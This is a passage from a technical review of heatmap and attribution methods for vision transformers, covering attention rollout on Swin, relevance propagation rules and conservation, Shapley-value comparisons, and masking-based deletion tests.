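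*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) retested these claims. In the largest DINOv2, a simple classifier given a single high-norm token identified the image's class 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an ordinary token. High-norm tokens were much less useful for identifying their own position in the grid (8 per cent, against 45 for ordinary tokens). Both results fit the idea that these tokens lose local information and gain global information. Registers removed the artefacts from the attention maps, and accuracy rose slightly, from 86.90 to 87.29 per cent. However, the study could test registers only on DINOv2, the one family it covered that has a released version with them.

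Other parts of the original account did not generalise. Darcet and colleagues associated high-norm tokens with networks of more than 300 million parameters, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in the small versions of DeiT3 and OpenCLIP. In DINOv2-L, a patch could dominate the attention map even when its token had an ordinary norm, so an engineer who checks only the norms could miss an artefact.

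Registers may not require retraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes high-norm tokens from an existing network by editing the activations of the neurons that create them. A heatmap made afterward describes the edited network, so it explains the original prediction only if the edit leaves that prediction essentially unchanged.

Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in Swin too, but clustered in coherent regions of the image instead of scattered as isolated spots. In Swin-S, the classifier did only slightly better with these tokens than with ordinary ones (76 per cent against 74). In a PVT, a classifier could identify the position of a high-norm token every time, which the team takes as a sign that these tokens store coarse spatial structure. The explanation may be simpler, because the test labels only the top 2 per cent of tokens as high-norm,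 or about one per image on a 7×7 grid. If that token always fell in the same cell, a classifier could name its position without learning anything about what the token stores.

### What a rollout for Swin needs

The standard rollout formula needs a class token and attention matrices that span the image. Swin has neither, so Nishankar and colleagues and Jia and colleagues treat rollout as undefined there. But information from every part of the image still reaches the classifier, and a longer product of matrices can trace it.

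The missing class token is the easiest problem to solve. Swin's classifier averages the 49 final tokens, so the calculation can start from a row $u$ that gives each token a weight of 1/49. For the last attention layer, this means averaging the attention that each token receives from all 49 tokens.

Swin-T's first stage produces 64 attention matrices per head, one for each window, with 49×49 entries each. Extending attention maps to Swin requires placing these in a single matrix of 3,136×3,136 entries, with zeros for every pair of tokens in different windows. More than 98 per cent of the entries in that matrix are zero.

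In every second layer the windows shift, so the same row and column of a window matrix refer to different tokens than in the previous layer. Swin slides the grid cyclically, which moves tokens from one edge of the image to the opposite edge, and a mask stops those tokens from attending to their new neighbours. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues point out that dividing the grid into windows and shifting it only reorder the tokens. An extension can therefore undo both steps exactly before it multiplies the matrices.

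Patch merging changes the number of tokens, so the matrices before and after it have different sizes. A further matrix $M_s$ has to connect them by dividing each merged token's score among its four source tokens. If $\hat{S}_s$ is the rollout product for stage $s$, the whole calculation is

$$r = u\,\hat{S}_4\,M_3\,\hat{S}_3\,M_2\,\hat{S}_2\,M_1\,\hat{S}_1$$

The row grows from 49 entries to 196, 784 and finally 3,136, one for each 4×4-pixel patch. The map may contain less detail than these small cells make it appear to. For example, if four tokens in a line merge in pairs and the later layers give the two merged tokens scores of 0.2 and 0.8, splitting each score evenly within its pair gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4). Any difference within a pair therefore has to come from the attention in earlier layers.

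The even division is also the weakest assumption in the extension. Swin multiplies each of the four tokens by a different part of a learned weight matrix and adds the results. If each token were just the number 1 and the weights were 3, 1, 0 and 0, the first token would supply three quarters of the result and the last two nothing, but an even division would still give each token a quarter. *Language models are good pathologists* (2022) carries rollout through a layer that reduces the number of tokens, but that layer uses attention, which provides the weights for the division, whereas patch merging has no attention weights.

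### Attempts to extend attention maps to Swin

Nguyen and colleagues applied the simpler gradient-weighted method to Swin and divided the scores evenly at patch merging. When they used only the last stage, the map highlighted the four corners of the image regardless of the object. Windows and merging are unlikely to be the cause, because the last stage of a standard Swin has a single window, no shift and no further merging.

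Nguyen and colleagues attribute the corners to layer normalisation. The corner tokens have unusually high variance, so normalisation scales them down, but the attention calculation does not account for this. They therefore divide each token's column of $\bar{A}$ by that token's standard deviation. The table shows the effect on Swin. The last two columns come from a masking test that tracks the network's accuracy as pixels are removed. For a good map, the result is high when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first and low when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first.

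| Map | Mean IoU (%) | Pixel accuracy (%) | Low scores removed first | High scores removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.06 | 62.63 | 57.11 | 43.17 |
| Divided by standard deviation | 49.38 | 69.75 | 62.11 | 37.83 |
| Same, with another stage added | 54.19 | 72.78 | 66.87 | 35.98 |

Every score improves at each step, so the correction does more than sharpen the outlines. The improvement doesn't prove the explanation, however, because dividing by the standard deviation would dim high-variance corners regardless of what made them bright. Tokens with a high standard deviation also have large norms, so the corners may be related to the artefact tokens in ViTs. But the high-norm tokens that Baxevanakis and colleagues saw in Swin were not confined to corners.

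Rasoulian, Salari and Xiao (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Intracranial Hemorrhage Segmentation using Head-Wise Gradient-Infused Self-Attention Maps*, avoid the merging rule. They train Swin-B to detect bleeding in brain scans, using only one label per image slice. For each layer, they weight the heads by the size of their gradients, average the attention each token receives within its window, and put the windows back in place. They enlarge the resulting maps and multiply them pixel by pixel across the first three stages.

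They measured the overlap with hand-drawn outlines by the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Their maps scored 0.444, compared with 0.387 for a version without gradients and 0.237 for Grad-CAM. A U-Net, a segmentation network that they trained on the outlines, scored 0.438. Grad-CAM usually found the right region but marked too large an area, as expected from a 12×12 grid when the bleeding is small.

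This is good evidence that Swin's early attention helps to outline small lesions, but weaker evidence that the maps explain the prediction. A pixel is bright if it receives attention in all three stages, whether or not its information reaches the classifier. The weighting also uses the size of the gradient and ignores its sign, so a head that counts against bleeding gets as much weight as one that counts for it. Finally, because each token's attention weights sum to one, averaging within windows gives every window's map the same total before any gradient weighting. A window of healthy tissue therefore starts with as much total attention as the window that contains the bleeding.

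Ahmadi and Kasaei (2024), in *Leveraging Swin Transformer for Local-to-Global Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, conclude that rollout isn't directly applicable to Swin, and they don't combine its attention maps. Their system, SWTformer, starts from a class activation map and refines it with features from all four stages. The refined version raised the mean intersection over union on Pascal VOC from 49.84 to 55.16 per cent, but it also trains the network with two extra objectives. Its maps therefore come from a different network, so the gain isn't evidence about how to explain an existing Swin.

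More recent work also looks for explanations outside the attention weights. *Medical Imaging Fusing Vision Transformer* (2026) uses Swin to screen for laryngeal cancer and sends the same image to MedSAM, a separate segmentation model. The region MedSAM highlights serves as the explanation. As the paper describes the system, MedSAM receives nothing from Swin, only the image, so the region would be the same whatever Swin had learned. The HiLRP method of Nishankar and colleagues does use Swin's internals, replacing the even division at patch merging with one based on the learned weights.

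## Relevance propagation and whether the scores add up

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the logit backwards through the network, one layer at a time, to the pixels. Bach and colleagues designed it in 2015 to measure each pixel's contribution to an image classifier's prediction, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers. The pixel scores add up to the logit only if every layer passes on exactly what it receives, and several layers in a transformer need a special rule to do this.

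### Dividing the logit backwards

In a linear layer, output $i$ is $z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}a_j$, so input $j$ contributes $w_{ij}a_j$ to it. If output $i$ has relevance $R_i$, the basic rule divides it in proportion to these contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{w_{ij}a_j}{z_i}R_i$$

Conservation follows in one line, because the contributions to each output add up to $z_i$:

$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_i \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}a_j}{z_i}R_i = \sum_i R_i$$

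Software adds a tiny number $\epsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Most layers also add a constant, called the bias, to each output. The share of relevance assigned to the bias never reaches the pixels, so it is missing from the heatmap, although *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) counts it as preserved.

On Swin, LRP's first step back from the logit gives each of the 49 final cells the same score as Grad-CAM does before clipping. LRP then continues through patch merging towards the pixels. Suppose four tokens with one channel each merge into one token with a relevance of 2. The table shows three ways to divide that relevance among the four tokens.

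| Token | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Basic rule | Positive weights only | γ-rule, γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.00 | 1.71 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −3 | −1.50 | 0 | −1.04 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The basic rule gives token 1 more than the total relevance and offsets the excess with a negative score for token 3. Nishankar and colleagues derive HiLRP's merging rule from the version that keeps only positive weights, but in practice they use the γ-rule, which multiplies positive weights by $1+\gamma$ and leaves negative ones unchanged. An even division, as in the rollout for Swin, would give each token 0.5. All four divisions conserve relevance, so we can't use conservation to determine which one is right.

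Keeping only positive weights also makes more sense when activations can't be negative. Swin's activations can be negative, so this rule, like Grad-CAM++, leaves out the evidence from negative activations with negative weights.

### Softmax, products and normalisation

The basic relevance propagation rule works for linear layers with fixed weights. But attention multiplies two quantities computed from the image, passes scores through a softmax and normalises the tokens. AttnLRP adds a rule for each of these operations.

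Products are the simplest case. Suppose an attention weight of 0.6 multiplies a value of 10 to give 6. If we treat each factor in turn as a fixed weight for the other, the basic rule assigns 6 to both, and the total relevance doubles. AttnLRP instead assigns half of the 6 to each factor. Achtibat and colleagues show that this equal split is also the Shapley division if a missing factor is set to zero, because the product is then zero whenever either factor is missing.

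For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues approximate the function by a straight line at the actual input. If $x_i$ is an input, $s_i$ the matching output and $R'_i$ that output's relevance, the rule is

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

A softmax turns inputs of 2 and 0 into outputs of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input gets 0.24 and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to a constant term, as it would to a bias. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is justified because a softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero. They also tried to make the scores add up by either spreading the constant's share evenly across the inputs or copying relevance straight through the softmax. On the language model LLaMA 2, both variants produced scores as large as $10^{15}$.

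The softmax rule also has a weakness, because its scores depend on how the network represents a calculation as well as on the result. Adding 10 to both inputs leaves the softmax output unchanged but changes the scores to 1.43 for the first input and −1.19 for the second.

CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids the softmax by treating attention weights as constants and sending all the relevance through the value vectors. In the earlier example with two patches, it gives patch 1 a score of 0.8 and patch 2 a score of 2.0 for "boat", which exactly match their contributions. But it doesn't explain why the class token attended to those patches. If a third patch mattered only because it redirected attention, CP-LRP would assign it no relevance.

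Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on ViT-B/16 with 3,200 ImageNet photographs. They removed pixels in order of score and measured the area between the logit curves for lowest-first and highest-first removal, where a larger area is better. AttnLRP scored 6.19, compared with 4.71 for KernelSHAP and 0.80 for Input×Gradient. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the basic rule but 6.06 with the γ-rule in its linear layers. Nearly all of AttnLRP's lead over the original CP-LRP therefore comes from the γ-rule rather than the treatment of the softmax. They acknowledge that γ needs tuning for each model and dataset.

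### How normalisation cancels the scores

If we double all the values in a token, the mean and spread that layer normalisation removes double too, and its output stays the same. Let $f(h)$ be the logit as a function of the values $h$ that enter the normalisation, and suppose $h$ has no other route to the logit. Then $f(th) = f(h)$ for every positive $t$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives

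$$\sum_i h_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i} = 0$$

The left side is the sum of the Input×Gradient scores, so the scores cancel however large the logit is. (Real layers add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the sum almost zero instead of exactly zero.)

A simplified example, without subtracting the mean, divides the vector (3, 4) by its length of 5 to get (0.6, 0.8) and uses the first number, 0.6, as the logit. The logit's gradient with respect to the original vector is (0.128, −0.096), and multiplying it by that vector gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384. These sum to zero because the numerator adds 0.6 to the total and the denominator subtracts 0.6.

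Treating the denominator as a constant makes the scores add up to the logit, because the first value then scores 3/5 = 0.6 and the second scores 0. AttnLRP's rule for layer normalisation, which copies relevance unchanged through the division, has the same effect. However, the map then leaves out the second value's effect on the logit. Raising that value from 4 to 5 lowers the logit from 0.60 to 0.51.

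A normalisation inside a transformer block doesn't reduce the map's total relevance to zero, because the residual connection carries relevance around it. But Swin has no such connection around the normalisation in its patch merging or the one before its classifier. If software has a rule for every layer except one of these, the total falls to zero there and stays at zero, because the earlier layers conserve the total they receive.

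### The same repair from the gradient side

In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) start from gradients and reach the same fix. They call a function complete if its output equals the sum of the Input×Gradient scores of its inputs and biases. Classical CNNs are complete because they are linear, apart from constants, close to any image. Mehri and colleagues prove that if two complete functions are multiplied, the scores of the product add up to twice its output, and if one is divided by the other, the scores of the quotient add up to zero.

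LibraGrad changes only the backward pass, so the prediction stays the same. It treats the attention weights and the denominators in layer normalisation as constants. Activation functions such as GELU multiply each value by a gate, a number that depends on that value, and LibraGrad treats the gate as a constant too. Where a network multiplies two parallel branches, it gives each branch half of the gradient.

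Mehri and colleagues tested whether each method's scores add up to the logit, using 100 photographs with each of seven transformers. The total for Libra FullGrad, which scores the biases as well as the input, differed from the logit by 0.0. The total for AttnLRP differed by 13.6 on average. Integrated Gradients should add up in theory, but its total differed by 6.2 because it approximates its integral in 50 steps. AttnLRP's larger gap partly reflects a difference in what the methods count, since AttnLRP lets biases absorb relevance and leaves that share out of the map.

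An ablation on the transformer EVA2-S shows which repairs matter. The score comes from removing the parts of the image with the highest relevance first, and higher is better.

| Version | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| All repairs | 71.7 |
| Without scores for the biases | 71.5 |
| Without the attention repair | 65.2 |
| Without the normalisation repair | 49.9 |
| Without either of these two repairs | 61.2 |
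| No repairs | 48.0 |

Removing only the normalisation repair eliminates nearly all of the gain, which supports the derivation above. It also reduces the gain more than removing both the normalisation and attention repairs, so a partly repaired backward pass can be worse than one with fewer repairs.

Leaving out the biases breaks the exact sum but lowers the score by only 0.2, which suggests that exact conservation matters little here. The definition of FullGrad+, the method in this ablation, also suggests this. FullGrad+ adds up the Input×Gradient maps of every layer. In a repaired network without biases, each map already sums to the logit, so 24 layers would give 24 times the logit. Libra FullGrad+ therefore doesn't conserve, yet it has better deletion scores than Libra FullGrad, which sums perfectly, and the best scores overall.

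The extra layers also explain most of the improvement on ViT-B. On ImageNet, the repairs raise Input×Gradient's deletion score only from 34.4 to 38.6, while repaired FullGrad+ scores 63.1 and a random map scores 26.5. Repaired Input×Gradient is essentially CP-LRP with the basic rule. The version of CP-LRP tested also matters. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations had no rule for the activation function in a transformer's MLP (the layers that process each token separately).

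AttnLRP scores only 38.5 in the same test, although it beat every rival on ViT-B/16 in Achtibat and colleagues' experiment. The two tests remove and score pixels differently, AttnLRP's result also depends on γ, and each team found its own method best. Mehri and colleagues tested no hierarchical transformer, so their results don't show how well LibraGrad works on Swin.

### HiLRP's four operation types

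HiLRP, from September 2026, extends relevance propagation to Swin and other hierarchical transformers. Nishankar and colleagues observe that these networks mostly arrange the same few operations in different ways. HiLRP sorts the operations into four types and applies one rule to each type.

| Type | Examples in Swin | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value projections; the projection in patch merging | γ-rule |
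| Product of two activations | Attention weights times values | Treat one factor as a constant |
| Normalisation or gate | Softmax, layer normalisation | Treat the denominator or gate as a constant |
| Reindexing | Window division, window shift, joining 2×2 tokens | Copy relevance to the matching position |

If each step conserves relevance, a chain of steps does too, so a new backbone needs no new derivation as long as the table covers all its operations. The table doesn't cover one of MobileViT-v2's normalisations, which uses statistics from the whole spatial map and so makes every position depend on the entire image. Nishankar and colleagues leave this network out of their conservation results.

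Nishankar and colleagues claim that, to their knowledge, no earlier method offered a unified framework for these architectures. But *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) had already presented a version of relevance propagation called DynamicLRP as independent of the model. DynamicLRP applies its rules to individual operations in the graph that the software records for computing gradients, not to named layers. Nishankar and colleagues neither cite DynamicLRP nor compare HiLRP with it.

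HiLRP handles attention as CP-LRP does, instead of using AttnLRP's softmax rule. In an ablation, Nishankar and colleagues found that CP-LRP's treatment kept 0.82 of the relevance and the softmax rule only 0.29. They chose CP-LRP's treatment even though it makes localisation somewhat worse on ViT-B. However, Achtibat and colleagues had measured almost the same faithfulness for the two methods on ViT-B/16, with AttnLRP slightly ahead (6.19 against 6.06) despite conserving less relevance.

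To show what the new rules add, Nishankar and colleagues also ran AttnLRP without them, using raw gradients wherever a rule was missing. AttnLRP therefore has scores even on networks where their August benchmark lists it as undefined. For 100 photographs, the table gives the Pointing Game score and the sum of the pixel scores divided by the logit, which should ideally be 1.

| Backbone | AttnLRP, Pointing Game | AttnLRP, sum | HiLRP, Pointing Game | HiLRP, sum |
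|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

AttnLRP's sum is three times too large on Swin-B and zero on the other four backbones, yet it localises well on all five.

Nishankar and colleagues blame the zeros on normalisation layers without a rule, as the derivation predicts. The library that supplied the networks, timm, defines its own variants of these layers, which can bypass a rule attached to the standard layer without raising an error. HiLRP therefore checks every normalisation that depends on the input and stops if one runs without its rule.

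The paper doesn't trace the 3.08 on Swin-B to a particular layer. A product without the halving rule can create extra relevance, so the attention layers are one possible source. An unrepaired normalisation in patch merging is an unlikely source, because it would push the sum towards zero.

### What a sum of 0.13 means

HiLRP's pixel scores on EfficientViT-B1 add up to only 13 per cent of the logit, so they don't usefully decompose the prediction, although Nishankar and colleagues call the method "conservation-valid" on all five backbones. If the logit is 8, the map accounts for about 1 and leaves 7 unassigned. A region whose scores total 0.5 could then be read as 6 per cent of the logit or as nearly half of the amount assigned to pixels.

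The proof is correct but covers less than the label suggests. It shows that each operation conserves relevance apart from the shares that go to biases and to $\epsilon$. In a high-precision reference implementation, patch merging was accurate to about $3 \times 10^{-16}$. The proof sets no limit on how much relevance the biases of a trained network absorb over dozens of layers. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that conservation is only approximate at the pixels, where they say the scores sum to between one sixth and four fifths of the logit, but their table includes two lower values, 0.13 and 0.16.

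They attribute the loss to the γ-rule in the patch embedding and the early convolutions. But the γ-rule as printed divides each contribution by the total of the adjusted contributions, so the shares add up to one for any γ, as the patch-merging example shows. Either the missing relevance goes somewhere else, or the code differs from the formula. Biases could plausibly absorb it. MaxViT and EfficientViT-B1, which have the lowest sums, both contain many convolutions, while Swin-B has the highest sum and only one convolution, its patch embedding.

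Nishankar and colleagues are also inconsistent about EfficientViT-B2. They write that its relevance grows sharply as γ approaches zero and that the default setting leaves some inflation, but the sum in their table is 0.35, which is a loss. Separate figures for the relevance absorbed by biases, convolutions and normalisations would settle both questions.

HiLRP's sums are still more informative than a sum of zero, where positive and negative scores cancel exactly and no region's score can be expressed as a fraction of the total. But correcting the sum doesn't by itself make a map meaningful. Dividing AttnLRP's scores on Swin-B by 3.08 would bring their average sum to 1 without changing how the pixels rank. A bad sum is a concern because the process that created or destroyed relevance may have affected some regions more than others, and the sum alone doesn't show whether it did.

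### Agreement with Shapley values

Shapley values are a way to check the regions themselves. Suppose a photograph has two segments, A and B. The logit is 0 with both hidden, 2 with only A visible, 1 with only B visible and 6 with both visible. Revealing A raises the logit by 2 if A comes first and by 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. The value for B is 2.5, and the two add up to 6, the logit with both visible.

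Many segments can be ordered in too many ways to try them all, so Nishankar and colleagues sampled 64 random orders per photograph for the comparison that showed Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT-B2. The table gives five methods' correlations with the Shapley ranking, each with a margin of about 0.06.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
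| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Saliency | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.240 |

On Swin-T, HiLRP is level with Grad-CAM. This is unsurprising because both methods start from the same division of the logit among 49 cells, and segments are too coarse for much of the detail HiLRP adds to improve its score. Nishankar and colleagues also treat the gap on PVT-v2 as noise. HiLRP is clearly ahead of Grad-CAM only on EfficientViT-B2, where it leads SmoothGrad by much less (0.417 against 0.321).

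Agreement with Shapley values doesn't seem to depend on conservation. Grad-CAM's clipped scores don't add up to the logit, yet they agree with Shapley values as well as HiLRP's do on Swin-T. Integrated Gradients' scores have a guaranteed total, apart from numerical error, but their agreement is only 0.192. HiLRP agrees with the Shapley ranking equally well on PVT-v2 and Swin-T, although its scores sum to only 0.38 of the logit on PVT-v2, compared with 0.77 on Swin-B, a larger version of Swin-T.

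The table omits the most useful comparison, AttnLRP without the new rules. If AttnLRP's maps matched the Shapley ranking as well as HiLRP's do, the new rules would have fixed the sums without improving the explanation. A much worse match would be the first good evidence on these networks that maps tend to be misleading when their scores don't add up.

Shapley values are not ground truth either, because they depend on how the image is divided into segments and on what replaces a hidden segment. A grey patch and a blurred one can change the logit by different amounts. A correlation of 0.53 also leaves much of the segments' ranking unexplained.

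Nishankar and colleagues also shift the photograph by whole attention windows and check whether the map moves with it. On Swin-T, HiLRP's maps before and after the shift correlate at about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. This can't establish their conclusion that the attribution tracks the model and not the image, because a simple edge filter's output would also move with the photograph. Randomising the network's weights is a more direct test of that claim.

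### What adding up can prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete, in the usual sense, if its scores add up to the change in the output between a baseline and the image. It is linear if its map for the sum of two functions is the sum of their separate maps. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, a condition neural networks easily meet, and applies to tasks such as describing the model's response near a given input and finding spurious features.

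Scores can add up to the correct total without showing how the output responds to a small change in a pixel. Consider a network with one pixel, $x$, and three possible logits, $x$, $2x - x^2$ and $3x - 2x^2$. Each logit is 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so with a baseline of 0, any complete method must give the pixel a score of 1 in all three cases. But at $x = 1$ the slopes are 1, 0 and −1, so brightening the pixel slightly would raise the first logit, leave the second almost unchanged and lower the third.

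Bilodeau and colleagues name Integrated Gradients and SHAP as examples. SHAP is based on Shapley values, so the theorem also bears on the Shapley ranking that Nishankar and colleagues use as a reference.

AttnLRP and HiLRP, as described here, don't meet the two conditions, because their scores don't add up to the logit on real networks and the γ-rule isn't linear. For example, if a logit is one subnetwork's output, 3, minus another's, 1, a linear method must assign them 3 and −1. With γ at 0.25, the γ-rule assigns 2.73 and −0.73. Libra FullGrad comes closer, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients and its scores add up exactly to the logit. But the theorem covers it only if completeness can include scores for biases, which aren't part of the image.

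A method that falls outside the theorem may still be unreliable. The one-pixel example doesn't need linearity, so it applies to any method whose scores add up to the logit, as HiLRP aims to ensure. A correct sum rules out some errors, such as relevance that vanishes in an unrepaired normalisation, but it doesn't show that the scores went to the right pixels or that they predict what happens when the image changes.

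Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define the task concretely. They find that once the task is defined, repeatedly evaluating the model on altered inputs can outperform many more complex attribution methods.

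## Masking the image: occlusion maps and deletion tests

The most direct way to test whether part of an image affected a network's output is to hide that part and run the network again. Masking methods build heatmaps from the resulting changes in output, and most faithfulness tests use such changes to evaluate heatmaps. Both assume that the output changes because the evidence is gone, not because the mask itself disturbs the network.

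### Three ways to build a map from masks

Occlusion slides a grey or black square across the photograph and records how far the output for the class falls at each position. RISE applies $N$ random masks $m_n$, each of which hides some pixels (0) and leaves others visible (1). Nishankar and colleagues give its score for pixel $p$ as

$$R_p = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_c(x\odot m_n)\,m_n(p)$$

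One masking method scores each pixel by the network's average output over the runs in which that pixel was visible. LIME divides the photograph into superpixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible. The model's coefficients are the superpixels' scores.

The two-segment photograph from the Shapley example shows how the three differ. Its logit is 0 with both segments hidden, 2 with only A visible, 1 with only B visible and 6 with both visible. If RISE and LIME try all four combinations equally often, the scores are as follows:

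| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5 | 4 |
| RISE | 4 | 3.5 |
| LIME | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The two segments together add 3 to the logit beyond what each adds alone. Occlusion counts that 3 twice, so its scores sum to 9. LIME divides it equally and here matches the Shapley values. RISE gives each segment the average output, 2.25, plus half of that segment's LIME score, so its maps are nearly flat. In the August benchmark, RISE's sparseness was between 0.02 and 0.04 on every backbone. A smooth map rescaled to run from 0 to 1 would have a much higher sparseness, which is another sign that the benchmark scored maps without the rescaling it describes.

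On one graphics card, averaged over the eight backbones, SmoothGrad took 0.02 seconds per image, RISE 0.67, LIME 1.49 and Occlusion 11.0. Occlusion maps for 1,000 photographs would therefore take about three hours per backbone. Occlusion's running time depends on how far the masking square moves at each step. A 16-pixel square needs 196 runs of the network if it moves by its own width, and 2,809 if it moves by four pixels. Nishankar and colleagues describe RISE as using thousands of masks, but 0.67 seconds is short for thousands of runs of a network as large as Swin-B, so they may have used fewer.

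### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes pixels or patches in order of their attribution score, highest first, and records the network's output after each step. A good map ranks the important evidence highest, so the output drops early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores them in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

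Suppose a photograph has four patches that contribute 5, 2, 1 and 0 to a logit of 8, and a heatmap ranks them correctly. The first two rows below show the logit as patches are deleted. The last column gives the area under the logit curve as a share of the largest possible area.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
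| Lowest score first | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Highest first, network disturbed by masks | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Lowest first, network disturbed by masks | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

Removing the lowest-scoring patches first is an insertion test run backwards. Both tests show the network the same images, with only the top-ranked patches visible, so they give the same area under the curve if they fill the hidden patches the same way. The gap between the first two rows, 0.50, measures how well the map orders the patches. A random order would give an average gap of zero.

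The last two rows add a flaw to the network, so that a mask anywhere on the image lowers the logit by a further 5, to a minimum of zero. The correct map's deletion area falls from 0.25 to 0.13, which looks like an improvement even though neither the map nor the evidence has changed. The gap between the two orders shrinks to 0.16, so the test separates good maps from bad ones less clearly.

### When the network reacts to the mask

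Real networks behave like this to varying degrees, because their training images seldom contain black squares. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the effect by removing 16×16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blackened the patches for ResNet-50, but for ViT-S, a plain vision transformer of similar size, they deleted the corresponding tokens, so the network processed fewer tokens.

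For one photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 changed its prediction to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. ViT-S still predicted "flatworm" in two of the three cases and predicted "sea slug" in the third. Across the photographs, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its prediction changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were masked first, and with a quarter of the image hidden, most of its new predictions had little to do with the original class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes the same contrast between ResNet-50 and ViTs that discard the masked tokens.

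The choice of filler colour can also change the heatmaps. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight different filler colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. On ResNet-50, the maps agreed hardly more than random maps would. On the ViT, they agreed perfectly, but only because the tokens for masked patches were deleted, so the filler colour was never used.

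They then removed the patches ranked highest by each of four maps: the network's own LIME map, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random map. On ResNet-50, the predictions changed at about the same rate with all four maps. On the ViT, they changed fastest with the network's own map, followed by the copy's.

Because masking was used both to make the LIME maps and to test them, the ResNet-50 result could mean that the maps were nearly random or that the test couldn't distinguish good maps from bad ones. The rapid changes when unimportant patches were removed first show that the test was at least partly at fault. When Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 with half of the patches blackened at random, its own map scored better than the other three. That training fixes the test and probably the maps too, but the result applies to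 the new network and can't show whether a heatmap of the original ResNet-50 was right.

### What dropping a token does

The comparison above changes both the network and the method of removing patches. Jain and colleagues separately analyse a ViT with blackened patches, a control that isolates the benefit of dropping tokens.

Dropping a token also changes the attention weights of the remaining tokens, so it isn't the same as subtracting the token's contribution. In the earlier example, the class token gave two patches attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and they contributed 0.8 and 2.0 to the "boat" logit, for a total of 2.8. If we drop the first patch, the softmax gives all of the attention to the second, and the logit rises to 10 even though the dropped patch's contribution was positive. Filling the patch with grey would instead leave a token in place to absorb some of the attention. The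 two methods therefore measure different effects, and neither is a neutral way to hide a patch.

A convolution has no equivalent of dropping a token, since it requires a value at every position. Swin can ignore a token during attention but not during patch merging. Attention inside a window ignores a token if the software sets that token's comparison scores to minus infinity before the softmax, and Swin already does this to separate tokens that the cyclic shift brings together. Patch merging, however, multiplies each 2×2 block by a fixed matrix that takes all four tokens as input.

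This obstacle disappears if the removed areas line up with the final grid. Each of the 49 final cells comes from an 8×8 block of the original tokens, or 32×32 pixels, and no merging step crosses the border between two cells. An engineer could therefore exclude whole cells from the attention in every layer and from the final average, and the hidden pixels would never affect the logit. This follows from Swin's design, but the models that Jain and colleagues list are all plain ViTs and ResNets, so it is unclear how well a trained Swin works with gaps in its windows. Removing whole cells would also limit a deletion test to 49 steps, compared with 196 on ViT-B/16. PVT-v2, MaxViT and EfficientViT contain convolutions that overlap or cross these borders, so they still need a filler.

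### Why Faithfulness Correlation separates no methods

Faithfulness Correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, replaces a random set $S$ of pixels with a filler and compares the change in the output with the scores of those pixels. After many trials on one image, it takes the correlation between the two:

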